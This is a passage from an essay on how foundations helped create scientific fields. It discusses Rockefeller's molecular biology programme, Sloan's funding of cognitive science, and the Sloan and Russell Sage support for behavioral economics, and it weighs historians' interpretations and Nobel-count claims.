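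Most of Weaver's grantees already had university posts when he funded them. By 1938 he was putting most of his money into biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments, laboratories and students. He also considered biophysics, but called it an "orphan subject" in which able young physicists saw little chance of a permanent job. The foundation was unwilling to endow the chairs and pay for the laboratories needed to build it up. Choosing established subjects made the later handover easier. When the project grants ended, a biochemist lost money for assistants and equipment but still had a salary and could apply to the NIH the next year.

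The work also promised medical results, which gave Congress an obvious reason to fund research on proteins, vitamins and heredity, even when a project was far from any treatment. Drug companies had started building up their own research in the 1930s and needed people with the same skills, so young molecular biologists had other employers. National security was the argument for publicly funding area studies, but the field had nothing like the constant demand from patients and companies for new medicines.

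Another difference is who chose the grants. Weaver could seek out a scientist he liked and quietly influence the proposal. The NIH and the NSF asked panels of researchers to judge applications, and Kohler notes that these panels and the agencies' far greater size limited what any one official could do. A change of director or political fashion was therefore less likely to end a line of research. Researchers could also turn to several agencies, whereas area studies centres had relied heavily on one programme in one department.

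But peer review might not have worked at the start. Weaver did not fund the older leaders of American biochemistry, because he thought outsiders to the discipline were doing the most promising work. If those leaders had refereed the proposals, they might well have preferred their own kind of research. By the 1950s, many of the researchers qualified to sit on panels had learned the new methods, some with Rockefeller funding. Kohler still regrets part of the change, because he thinks public funders have tended either to aim at practical ends or to lack the "keen and discriminating vision" that a good foundation officer could bring.

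### Partnership, social control or neither

Historians disagree about what the foundation did to biology. Kohler describes a near-partnership in which Weaver balanced the trustees' wishes against the scientists'. His evidence comes mostly from the foundation's memos, minutes and diaries, which show officers arguing with trustees and revising their plans. These records are very good evidence of how the foundation made decisions, but less useful for finding out what scientists would have done without it. In a later book, Kohler wrote that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping individuals who worked across disciplines.

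In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay argues that molecular biology developed to serve a political purpose, a social agenda shared by the foundation and Caltech's biologists. She quotes Mason, who said that the foundation's programme addressed human behaviour "with the aim of control through understanding" (reproduced in CounterPunch's *The Meaning of Life*, 2017). Weaver's reports also support her view. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might one day allow people to "breed, in the future, superior men" and whether science could bring sex under "rational control".

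A Caltech biologist who had reviewed Kay's book replied in the institute's magazine that scientists simply "don't think that way" (Caltech's *Letters*). That may be true, but Kay's point was about the funder, and a foundation can choose a chemist for reasons the chemist has never considered. Kohler's account contains better objections. Rockefeller had dropped an earlier programme on human heredity and race when it reorganised in 1928. In 1934 Weaver was writing for trustees who wanted useful results during the Depression, and one of them thought much of the money should go to the study of crime. In 1937 the foundation moved research on hormones and sex to its medical division, somewhat to Weaver's relief. The money increasingly went to the chemistry of cells, which was of little immediate use for controlling people. Kay has strong evidence about how the foundation justified the programme,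 but less evidence that this purpose shaped what Pauling and the others found.

Abir-Am doubts that Rockefeller's policy created the discipline at all. In a 1982 article she argued that the foundation sped up the use of physicists' tools in biology, which she called colonisation, but that molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s and under other influences, including government money. Four scholars published replies that year, and García Deister (2011) sets out the main arguments in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Edward Yoxen held that the foundation had selected problems as well as tools, and so changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. John Fuerst similarly argued that physics had defined the new field's questions. Abir-Am answered that they were wrong to assume that the foundation's philosophy had determined its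 grants.

García Deister goes further than Abir-Am. She thinks histories of the field rely on hindsight when they present Monod and Jacob's 1961 model of how genes switch on and off as the solution to one of the fundamental problems Rockefeller had funded people to solve. They often present it this way, as if somebody had set the problem in the 1930s.

The two most famous discoveries about DNA fit Abir-Am's version fairly well. In 1944 three scientists showed that genes are made of DNA, but they worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which Flexner had run on principles opposite to Weaver's. The discovery of DNA's structure at Cambridge in 1953 owed more to Weaver's programme, which had paid for some of the laboratory's X-ray equipment, though nobody at the foundation had asked for the structure. More recent scholarship also makes it hard to give any one funder most of the credit. *The molecular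 vista* (2021) stresses chemistry, where older histories gave physicists the leading role, and *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* (2023) concludes that the field had many origins. Still, without Rockefeller's money, biologists would probably have received the new instruments later, and fewer physicists and chemists would have known how to use them on living things.

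### Counting Nobel laureates

Admirers of Weaver often make their case by saying that 15 of 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people with Rockefeller funding. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* adds Weaver's remark that the money had come, on average, over 19 years before the prize. FreakTakes repeats the count in an essay that proposes Weaver as a model for a new donor, the OpenAI Foundation.

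The long gap counters the suspicion that Rockefeller simply gave money to people who were already famous, but it does not show that the grants caused the discoveries. Before the war Rockefeller was the main funder of basic biology, so most able people in the subject may have received something from it. If it had supported 80% of the scientists with a realistic chance of a prize, we would expect its grantees to win about 14 of the 18 prizes even if its money had made no difference to their work. Weaver also tried to pick the best scientists, who were more likely to win prizes whoever funded them. And because there is no Nobel Prize for molecular biology, somebody had to decide afterwards which prizes to include in the list.

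Other funders also report many Nobel laureates. The NIH's *Nobel Laureates* lists 138 up to 2012. RCSA, a much smaller American foundation for young scientists, claims 44 over a century in its own *Nobel Laureates*. One is the chemist Harold Urey, who won in 1934 but received the foundation's grant only in 1938. Rockefeller also funded Urey, in the year he won. The NSF at least marks the eight of its 41 medicine laureates whom it supported only after they had won.

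The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Medical Philanthropy Sprouts 61 Nobel Prizes* makes the same distinction, counting 47 laureates in medicine, biochemistry and health whom Rockefeller supported before the prize and 14 whom it supported only afterwards. But even a grant that came first may have had little to do with the prize. The Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* includes Leopold Ruzicka, whose support began in 1938, the year before he won. It also includes Henrik Dam, who discovered vitamin K by accident during a Rockefeller-funded study of cholesterol. Dam's grant clearly helped, though it led to a discovery the foundation had not planned.

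A fairer test would compare Weaver's grantees with similar scientists he considered but turned down, and would count the grantees who never produced much as well as the Nobel winners. The Nobel count is good evidence that Rockefeller found many gifted people early, but it doesn't show how many of them would have done the same work with somebody else's money.

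## Cognitive science: the Sloan Foundation, a society and a journal

Cognitive scientists study how people, animals and machines perceive, remember, reason and use language. They come from psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for university centres in the field in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then moved on to other subjects, including behavioral economics. Cognitive science still has a society, journals and a few departments, but some cognitive scientists argued in 2019 that it had never become the unified science its founders intended.

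### Six disciplines and one foundation

For much of the twentieth century, most American experimental psychologists were behaviourists, who studied measurable behaviour and not the mind. By the mid-1950s some were abandoning behaviourism, while linguists and the first artificial intelligence researchers were studying mental processes in their own ways. The psychologist George Miller dated the start of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. That day Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a computer program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, recalled leaving with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that these lines of research were pieces of a larger whole.

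The Carnegie Corporation, one of the founders of area studies, funded this work before Sloan did. In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner used a Carnegie grant to open a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. The University of Chicago and Hampshire College had formal programmes by about 1970. But the field did not yet have a shared name. Harvard called it cognitive studies, Carnegie-Mellon called it information-processing psychology, and researchers in La Jolla, home of the University of California, San Diego, called it cognitive science. According to Miller, the name did not really matter until Sloan became interested in 1976.

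Sloan had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind, and they chose the label "cognitive science". Miller heard of the plan in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of Sloan's staff, who was considering whether to recommend an investment in artificial intelligence. Miller argued ("shamelessly", he wrote) that the universities would spend such a grant on computers, and that AI was only part of a much larger movement involving at least six disciplines. Sloan was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it welcomed a wider group of grantees. If Miller remembered this correctly 25 years later, the field got its official boundaries partly because Sloan needed to spread its grants among more institutions.

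Sloan then assembled a committee to describe the state of cognitive science in 1978. It met once, in Kansas City. The members knew their own fields and had heard of two or three interesting findings in others, but after some hours they became unwilling to judge work outside their own disciplines. So each member summarized one field, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" a report. Its only figure was a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. A line joined two disciplines if researchers were already combining their tools, as computational linguists did with linguistics and computer science. The committee drew lines between 11 of the 15 possible pairs. Miller considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central and the other three disciplines peripheral.

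A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. The foundation gave several universities grants on condition that they used the money to promote communication between disciplines. Many of the larger grants set up research centres, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993), the report of a workshop for the NSF. Sloan also paid for three conferences on how to teach the subject. One of its smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell Medical School, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought.

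Interdisciplinary seminars and symposia flourished for several years, and Miller thought that many scholars came to know and tolerate each other's work. Weaver's grants in biology had often paid a biologist and a physicist to solve a problem together. Communication is a more modest goal than joint research, and a university can easily drop a seminar series once its funding ends.

Sloan had planned a temporary effort from the start, and Miller regretted that it "did not follow up". *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that takes many of its examples from Sloan's later work, advises foundations to prepare grantees for the end of their funding. They can, for example, help researchers find a place in government programmes or close projects responsibly. Miller's account of cognitive science mentions no such preparation.

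### What a society can pay for

The journal *Cognitive Science* first appeared in 1977. A 1979 conference in La Jolla served as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, which took over the journal in 1980. Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe the La Jolla meeting as a product of Sloan's grant to the University of California, San Diego, in *History and core themes*. The Cognitive Science Society (1981) also acknowledged a Sloan grant towards its third conference, held in Berkeley. The field's most independent institution therefore began with help from the field's main donor, though a society costs so little to run that it can soon manage without such help.

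A learned society usually has three sources of income. Members pay annual dues, often in return for the journal and a cheaper conference ticket. Conference attendees pay fees, which may bring in slightly more than the event costs. A commercial publisher may also pay the society for the right to sell its journal to university libraries. The Cognitive Science Society holds the copyright in a second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which appears on the website of the publisher Wiley.

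Suppose that a society collects $75 a year from each of its 1,500 members, or $112,500 in total. Its conference makes a profit of $30,000 and its publisher pays it $150,000, bringing its annual income to $292,500. (These figures are invented to give a sense of scale.) The society must use this income to pay an administrator, the editors' expenses and some travel grants for students. Even if it spent nothing on these, it would need just over four years to save $1.2 million, the amount that each university chosen for a later foundation programme received for a single centre.

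A society of this size cannot employ researchers, run laboratories or support doctoral students for years. It can operate cheaply because its editors, referees and officers are mostly unpaid volunteers whose salaries come from universities. If those universities stopped hiring cognitive scientists, the society would lose its volunteers and much of its income at once. Publishing income is also at risk because libraries can cancel subscriptions and researchers can post their papers free online.

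Owning a journal still helps a young field a great deal, because the society can choose the editors, who choose the referees. Researchers whose papers combine psychology and computing do not have to persuade a psychology journal that the computing belongs there. But hiring committees decide how much an article in the new journal counts, and in most universities those committees belong to the older disciplines.

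A journal does not guarantee a balance between the disciplines either. Even at the beginning, *Cognitive Science* drew largely on two of the six disciplines in Sloan's hexagon. Abrahamsen and Bechtel looked up where the authors in its first volume worked, and found that eight articles came from computer science, six from psychology and one from both. Most of the articles concerned computational models. Philosophers took part in the wider debates, but anthropology contributed mainly through one specialised subfield, and cognitive scientists made no major attempt in those years to connect their work with neuroscience.

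### The money after Sloan

Several funders paid for parts of the field in the 1980s and 1990s. One was the System Development Foundation, which had grown out of a corporation and intended to spend all its money. It made most of its grants between 1980 and 1988, according to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*. Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information opened early in 1983 and grew out of a long-standing collaboration, as The FINITE STRING Newsletter's *Center for the Study of Language and Information* reported at the time. The index to Stanford University Libraries' *Stanford University, Sponsored Projects Office, Grant Award Files* lists the foundation with the centre and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory for 1983. A centre cannot depend for long on a donor that is spending the last of its money, and the donor cannot rescue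 it if it fails to find other funding.

The next large private programme covered a narrower subject, cognitive neuroscience. The James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts put up $12 million for it in 1989. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that they would give $1.2 million to each of six institutions, or 60% of the total. The James S. McDonnell Foundation lists one of these grants under Terrence Sejnowski at San Diego. Other recipients included Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins and the University of Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. These donors paid to bring neurobiologists and cognitive scientists together, and had little reason to support the philosophers and anthropologists in Sloan's original six disciplines.

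Federal agencies also supported cognitive scientists, often under other names. In 1992 MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences received $3 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a centre on how people and computers learn (MIT News' *NSF Funds New Learning Center*). The NSF (1997) later announced 28 grants worth more than $22.5 million, or about $800,000 each, for research on "learning and intelligent systems". Brown University's *$1.7-million grant for cross-training graduate students in three areas* (1998) describes a three-year NSF grant to train students across cognitive and linguistic sciences, applied mathematics and computer science. Officials from the National Institute of Mental Health and the Office of Naval Research attended the 1993 teaching workshop, so researchers probably had more than one agency to approach, as molecular biologists did. The drawback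 of funding by topic is that psychologists and computer scientists with no attachment to cognitive science can win the same grants.

Universities gave the field a more mixed reception. By 1993 Stillings and the other workshop members had found more than 40 undergraduate programmes in the United States but only a few departments, including those at Brown, MIT and San Diego. Most programmes borrowed teachers from older departments, which could see the programmes as competitors for students, space and new posts. Programme directors often had to renegotiate teaching and budgets, and found it hard to get permission to hire. Some academics began to fear that helping to start a programme would hurt their chances of tenure.

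Student numbers were also low. A typical programme attracted 1% or 2% of each class, which at a small college might mean four or five people, and almost none in a bad year. Workshop members wanted a new round of grants from government and foundations to develop courses and teaching materials. Most of them taught in such programmes, so they had an obvious interest in asking for money. They had no similar reason to exaggerate how few students they attracted, which makes the enrolment figures more convincing than the request.

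A department has better prospects because it can hire people whose work fits no other discipline. At San Diego in 1993, students took ten integrated core courses designed for the subject. Departments also produce graduates who think of themselves as cognitive scientists, and a few of them become rich. Robert Glushko took his PhD at San Diego, then built and sold several companies. According to UC San Diego, he has since endowed chairs there in honour of his teachers. Such gifts can replace a foundation only very slowly, because graduates need time to become wealthy.

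### The 2019 study and the replies

Rafael Núñez, of San Diego's department, and five colleagues published *What Happened to Cognitive Science?* in the journal Nature Human Behaviour in 2019. They wanted to know whether the field had moved from multidisciplinary, with several disciplines cooperating, to interdisciplinary, with its own shared theory and method. In his 1985 history of the field, the psychologist Howard Gardner had described these as a weak and a strong version of cognitive science, and in the strong version the disciplines would eventually blend into one.

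Núñez and his colleagues used four indicators to assess whether cognitive science had become a unified field. Using more than 1,000 articles in *Cognitive Science*, they examined where authors worked and what they cited. They also compared the courses that universities required for degrees in the subject, and checked in which disciplines its current professors had trained. In a unified field, one would expect degrees to have a common core, for example, and more professors to hold doctorates in cognitive science itself. Psychology was overwhelmingly dominant among both the authors' departments and their citations, and degree programmes lacked a consistent curriculum. The team concluded that cognitive science had failed to become a coherent field.

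The society's own journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, printed 11 commentaries on this, debating whether the field had failed. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, objected to the criteria and maintained that research and teaching were thriving. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, defended a field with many approaches. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepted much of the evidence but argued that, although the version of cognitive science planned in the late 1970s may have died, the field was "alive and well" on a path its founders had not expected.

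In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like*, Schunn (2019) thought that Núñez and his colleagues had announced the field's end too early. He criticised their cluster analysis, which sorts items by similarity, because the kind they used can only produce a tree. A tree puts each item on a single branch, so it poorly represents work that belongs equally to two or three disciplines. In *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, the computer scientists Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019) conceded that the field had converged in many ways with cognitive psychology, but thought it had kept a distinctive interdisciplinary character.

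Núñez's team replied in *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, repeating that many disciplines working side by side do not amount to one integrated field. They pointed again to the inconsistent curricula, the missing conceptual core and the imbalance between disciplines. Their criticism of the curricula has support from teachers inside the field. Stillings and the other workshop members had already complained in 1993 that programmes varied too much and needed a common core, though they also saw a strong family resemblance between programmes and thought some of the variety was healthy experiment.

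The figures on authors are harder to interpret. An author's affiliation shows which department employs them, and universities have far more psychology departments than cognitive science departments. A psychologist who builds computer models of memory is counted as a psychologist, even if a psychology department in 1950 would never have hired anyone to do that. *A Simple, interpretable method to identify surprising topic shifts in scientific fields* makes a related distinction between the context of research, such as authors and citations, and its content. Its method searches the text of articles for topics that have appeared or vanished. Two people in the same department may study very different things, so content is the better guide to whether ideas from the other disciplines survived.

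Computer scientists were the largest group of authors in the 1977 volume, with psychologists close behind, which also makes it less convincing that psychology simply took over. Since then, computer scientists seem to have become a much smaller part of the journal. They had their own discipline to go back to, and some had never wanted to merge with the others. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reviewed Gardner's book from the standpoint of AI in his *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner* (1986). His main complaint was that the book did not grant AI enough autonomy.

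### Did Sloan get what it paid for?

Cognitive science has lasted more than 40 years since Sloan's first grants and no longer needs the foundation. Whether it achieved Sloan's aim depends on which aim one means. Sloan's gr"conditions" included communication between disciplines, and by Miller's account the universities achieved this, at least for several years. Some of that communication had lasting results. In June 1979, when San Diego had its Sloan grant, a small conference there brought together neuroscientists, psychologists, engineers and AI researchers working on artificial neural networks. Abrahamsen and Bechtel call the meeting a turning point in the revival of these networks. They do not credit Sloan with it, though it was the sort of exchange the foundation had hoped to encourage.

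White and Singer had wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. Cognitive neuroscientists have done most to connect them, using brain imaging and other methods that hardly existed in 1978. Gazzaniga's small grant may therefore have done more for White and Singer's purpose than some of the large centres did. The blog post *The Demise of Cognitive Science* describes cognitive neuroscience as cognitive science's replacement, because its explanations can be tested against evidence about the brain. On that view, Sloan achieved its purpose at the expense of the field it had named. *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* instead treats cognitive science as a research programme whose mix of disciplines has always changed, which would make the growing share of neuroscience just the latest change.

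The most ambitious aim was a single science of the mind, and Núñez and his colleagues make a stronger case than their critics that the field did not achieve it. Most of the critics defended a field with several approaches and did not try to show that the disciplines had merged. The lack of a merger may have helped cognitive scientists stay employed. A psychologist could attend the society's conferences, publish in its journal and keep a permanent post in a psychology department, whether or not the university created a department of cognitive science. Miller himself came to prefer "the cognitive sciences, in the plural", though he admitted that he still could not resist the original dream of a unified science.

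## Behavioral economics: foundation money and absorption into economics

Behavioral economists use findings from psychology to correct the way economics describes people's choices. In the standard theory, the value you place on a mug hardly depends on whether you already own it. If an experimenter gives mugs to a random half of a class and lets the students trade, about half the mugs should change hands, because the students who like mugs most are as likely to start without one as with one. In experiments far fewer do, because owners ask much more than the other students will pay. Economists call this the endowment effect, and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If losses count double, a student who would pay $3 for a mug may ask $6 to part with one, and so turn down a classmate's offer of $5.

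The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky came up with many of the first ideas in behavioral economics, and the economist Richard Thaler did most to bring them into economics. The Sloan Foundation, which had recently paid for centres in cognitive science, began funding the work in the early 1980s, and the smaller Russell Sage Foundation later took over. Economics departments now employ many behavioral economists as ordinary economists, so the field is a much clearer example than cognitive science of a field absorbed into an existing discipline.

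### Wanner's programme

Eric Wanner had a doctorate in psychology and had edited a series of books on cognitive science at Harvard University Press, with Kahneman and Tversky among his advisers. He joined Sloan in 1982 and wanted to bring psychologists and economists together. At a cognitive science conference in Rochester, he asked Kahneman and Tversky how a foundation could help. In a recollection reprinted by the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman says he replied that nobody could "spend a lot of money honestly" on such a project. He also saw no point in paying psychologists to win over economists, and advised Wanner to back the few economists who were already willing to learn from psychology.

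Wanner took the advice. His first grant paid for Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman at the University of British Columbia. Kahneman remembered this as a Russell Sage grant, but Bhide's *Richard Thaler & Co* attributes it to Sloan. Bhide is almost certainly right, because Wanner did not become president of Russell Sage until 1986.

The formal programme began at Sloan in 1984. According to *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022), Russell Sage joined in 1986, Sloan withdrew in 1989, and the programme closed in its original form in 1992. Svorenčík and Truc wrote it for a National Academies committee that Sloan helped to fund. In the first eight years, Russell Sage made 60 research awards, hosted three groups of visiting scholars and set up several working groups.

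Floris Heukelom, who has studied the programme most closely, thinks the money mattered less than Wanner's careful management and the "sense of mission" the researchers gained. Wanner balanced psychologists and economists in his advisory committee, invitations and grants so that neither group would feel dominated. Heukelom sees Warren Weaver as Wanner's model, since both men picked a few researchers and stayed with them until they succeeded. *Behavioral economics*, a collection of research notes on what other young fields could learn from this one, quotes Heukelom at length.

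In 1985 Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner decided to promote research on financial markets, because economists thought these were the most efficient markets and so the least open to irrational behaviour. Wanner recalled that some financial economists gave "brutal" papers at a 1986 conference in Chicago and tried to laugh behavioral finance out of existence. But finance had a practical advantage over questionnaires, because believers in efficient markets had already built large databases of stock prices and models of what those prices should be, and their opponents could use both. From 1991 Russell Sage paid for workshops at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of leading American economists. Thaler ran the first with Robert Shiller of Yale. Bhide, who attended throughout the 1990s, remembers small rooms and a few very engaged participants, some of whom later published their papers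 in top journals.

### The Roundtable and its summer institutes

When the Russell Sage trustees reviewed the programme in 1992, they cut its budget and asked for more work on social problems and policy, but they did not want to choose the problems themselves. The programme's participants elected the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, and the foundation gave it a budget that started at $100,000 a year. Its ten founding members, who included Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and Shiller, could spend this more or less as they liked.

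The Roundtable put bringing young scholars into the field ahead of policy. Thaler recalled that its members thought this was the best use of so little money. They offered small grants to advanced doctoral students and to junior faculty no more than two years out of graduate school. The usual maximum was $7,500, according to a notice from Seton Hall University. At that size, the Roundtable's entire first annual budget would have paid for only 13 grants.

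Kahneman suggested a summer school, and he, Thaler and Colin Camerer of Caltech organised the first in 1994. At each school, about 30 people, most of them doctoral students, spend up to two weeks learning how to use psychology in economic research and discussing their own ideas with leading researchers. In the 1990s, few of their universities could have taught them this. The Russell Sage Foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute* lists an award of $199,998 for that year's school, or about $6,700 per participant. The 2026 school was the sixteenth, so probably fewer than 500 people have attended since 1994.

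The Russell Sage Foundation says that most leaders of the field were once students at a summer institute, but the organisers choose people who are likely to do well anyway. In its announcement for 2026, the foundation asked referees for each applicant's approximate rank in their doctoral class. Thaler makes a more modest claim that is easier to believe. He says the institutes made some of the best students seriously consider behavioral economics as a career, and introduced them to others who were considering it too.

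Researchers were probably better than a foundation's staff at spotting talent in a technical subject. The Roundtable's choice of training over policy also suggests that its freedom was real. But Wanner had chosen many of the people who elected its first members, and Svorenčík and Truc describe the Roundtable as a gatekeeper as well as the field's main promoter. A young economist who thought Kahneman and Tversky had taken the wrong approach would have had to ask the pair's friends and collaborators for money. Thaler and David Laibson, a Harvard economist who now runs the institutes with Matthew Rabin, also became trustees of the foundation. This gave the field's leaders a say over their donor, an unusual kind of independence that did little to help outsiders.

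### How economics departments came to pay

Economics began to absorb the field when Kahneman and Tversky chose to publish their most important paper in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, in 1979. Economists usually assumed that a person facing a risk weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The two psychologists instead proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and give losses more weight. Heukelom found that they had nearly finished the argument after about a year and spent another four adapting it for economists. Kahneman believed the same paper would have had little effect on economics if it had appeared in a psychology journal. From 1987 Thaler also wrote a column called "Anomalies" in a widely read economics journal, describing behaviour that the standard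 theory could not explain.

Mathematics mattered as much as the choice of journal. Kahneman thought that every social science has "ritual tests of competence", which usually concern a paper's form rather than its substance. Prospect theory passed them because it was a formal mathematical theory. Economists could put its formula into a familiar model in place of the old one and work out what would change in, say, saving or insurance, without learning a new way of doing research.

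The summer institutes then trained students whom ordinary departments would want to hire. A labour economist who uses psychology to explain wages can still teach labour economics, so a department can hire her into an existing post without creating a new kind of professorship. If she costs the university $200,000 a year for 30 years (an invented but plausible figure), it will spend $6 million on someone whose summer school cost the foundation less than $7,000. Some AI safety researchers are trying a similar route through machine learning departments.

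In 1982 a rival group of economists from several schools of thought instead founded the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics, which had links to a ten-year-old specialist journal. Its members argued about whether to "chip away at" mainstream economics or add to it, and whether to call themselves behavioral economists at all. Thaler was one of the society's founders, but neither he nor Kahneman published in the journal. The society stopped work in 1988 and resumed in 1992 without the leading figures of the Sloan and Russell Sage group. A society and a journal had helped hold cognitive science together, but in behavioral economics they did little to change mainstream economics. The rival group also held more varied and rebellious views, so its choice of journals can explain only part of the difference in influence.

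### How far the absorption went

Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, Shiller in 2013 and Thaler in 2017. Shiller shared his with Eugene Fama, the best-known defender of the efficient-markets hypothesis, which behavioral finance had set out to challenge, so economists had not settled that dispute. The Russell Sage Foundation also lists George Akerlof and Thomas Schelling, both founding members of the Roundtable, among the laureates connected with it. Their prizes are weaker evidence, because both men were eminent before the Roundtable existed and won mainly for other work.

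Teaching and hiring may be better signs of absorption than prizes. Camerer told CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, that there were enough good papers to teach a doctoral course by 1998 or 2000, but not in 1994. Former students of the institutes got posts at Harvard and Berkeley, and Thaler moved to Chicago, where the finance economists had been hostile. The number of publications grew very quickly from the end of the 1990s. Americans writing without European co-authors produced about 75% of the field's articles in the 1980s but only 30% by the end of the 2010s, as centres opened in cities such as Zurich, Amsterdam and Bonn. The American Economic Association's subject codes, which economists use to classify their papers, have included behavioral economics since 2008. In one survey of eminent economists, 93% agreed that the field had helped to predict market outcomes that fully rational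 models do not.

Absorption was still incomplete in some places. NOMIS Foundation's *Attentional and Perceptual Foundations of Economic Behavior*, which describes a project that began in 2018, said that many departments gave the field too little space in their core courses and that macroeconomists made little use of it. The project's backers wanted to fill that gap, so they had some reason to stress it. The Russell Sage Foundation has since merged its behavioral economics programme into a broader one. Its *Behavioral Economics*, the last description of the old programme, invited research that might "eventually eliminate the distinction" between behavioral economics and the rest of economics.

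The field's reputation now rests partly on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made them famous with a book in 2008, and by 2017 the OECD had counted 202 institutions that applied behavioural research to public policy. In 2022, however, Maier and colleagues reanalysed published studies of nudges and, after adjusting for journals' preference for positive results, found no evidence of an average effect. Svorenčík and Truc add that some nudges work and their success varies greatly by subject and setting. In Danish savings records, for instance, changing the default raised saving more effectively than changing tax subsidies. The dispute damages the broad claim that nudging works, but it does less damage to older laboratory findings, which sceptical economists had spent years trying to overturn. The summer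 institute held a session on the reliability of behavioural research in 2022, so the field's leaders were at least teaching their students about the problem.

### The price

Some critics think the field won acceptance by giving up its more radical ideas. Esther-Mirjam Sent's *Behavioral economics* (*History of Political Economy*, 2004) distinguishes the "new" field from an "old" one that had begun decades earlier. The old field's best-known founder was Herbert Simon, who also helped to start research on artificial intelligence. Simon argued that people have too little time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. He wanted economists to study the steps people and firms take to reach decisions. For a family buying a house, that would mean finding out which houses they visited, in what order, and why they stopped looking.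 Kahneman and Tversky instead kept the standard theory as the definition of a rational choice and measured how far people departed from it.

The plan in 1984 was for Wanner's programme to support both Simon's approach and research on departures from rational choice, but the second had become dominant by 1985. In January 1986 Simon wrote to Wanner that the programme took "too seriously the premises of contemporary economic methodology", in which models come first and evidence afterwards. He said economists were ignoring a large body of existing evidence.

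Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) made a related complaint in *As-If Behavioral Economics*. Economists had long defended unrealistic models by saying that people behave as if they were solving the equations, and behavioral economists added psychological terms to the equations but kept the same defence. A model with an extra term for losses may fit the data better, but it is no more likely to describe how people actually make decisions. Heukelom's doctoral thesis, *Kahneman and Tversky and the making of behavioral economics* (2009), similarly concluded that the field claimed Simon's heritage but remained firmly attached to Kahneman and Tversky's framework.

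Defenders reply that economists accepted the newer version because it had better evidence and was more useful. Simon had shown that people make errors, but random errors need not change a model's predictions much, because they tend to cancel out. Kahneman and Tversky showed that people err in the same direction, which does change the predictions. Economists also tested the psychologists' results. Psychologists had found that people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at Caltech, suspected that the experiments were at fault. They listed 13 possible explanations, among them that psychologists had a reputation for deceiving their subjects and that most of the choices had been hypothetical. They reran the experiment outside psychology, paid people according to their choices, and still found the effect. Their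 study came out in 1979, before Wanner had made any grants.

Some experiments also support keeping the standard theory. Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize with Kahneman, found that when people repeatedly traded goods for consumption, prices ended up roughly where the theory predicts, even when the traders were poorly informed and made mistakes. In markets for assets that people could resell, bubbles formed and burst. The theory therefore described some markets well and others badly, which is a reason to amend it rather than discard it.

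The defenders have the better explanation of why economists listened to Kahneman and Tversky. They answer Berg and Gigerenzer less well, because a researcher who only measures departures from a theory will not discover whether a different theory would describe the whole decision better. Answering Simon's questions required other methods, such as recording how people search, and a young economist had little to gain from using them if hiring committees rewarded elegant models.

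The foundations don't deserve most of the blame for this. Simon had won a Nobel Prize in 1978, and economists cited him often, but mostly for one 1955 article that was closest to their own mathematical style. He had already turned much of his attention to psychology and AI. His group also had rich backers, the Ford Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research, but still did not change the discipline. Wanner's programme probably strengthened a choice that most economists had already made.

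Absorption also affected the field's advice to governments. Economists traditionally hold that consumers are the best judges of their own interests, and evidence of systematic mistakes might seem to justify much stricter regulation. In 1998 Thaler, Sunstein and Christine Jolls deliberately put the case as mildly as they could, calling it "anti-antipaternalism", and nudges grew out of that work. In 2022 Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued that this approach had produced disappointingly modest results and drawn attention away from reforms to laws and institutions. Loewenstein was a founding member of the Roundtable, and blamed himself as much as anyone. He was still on the visiting faculty of the 2026 summer institute, so a prominent insider could attack the field's most popular idea without being shut out, though it is harder to know whether a student could have done the same.

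### What $8.3 million bought

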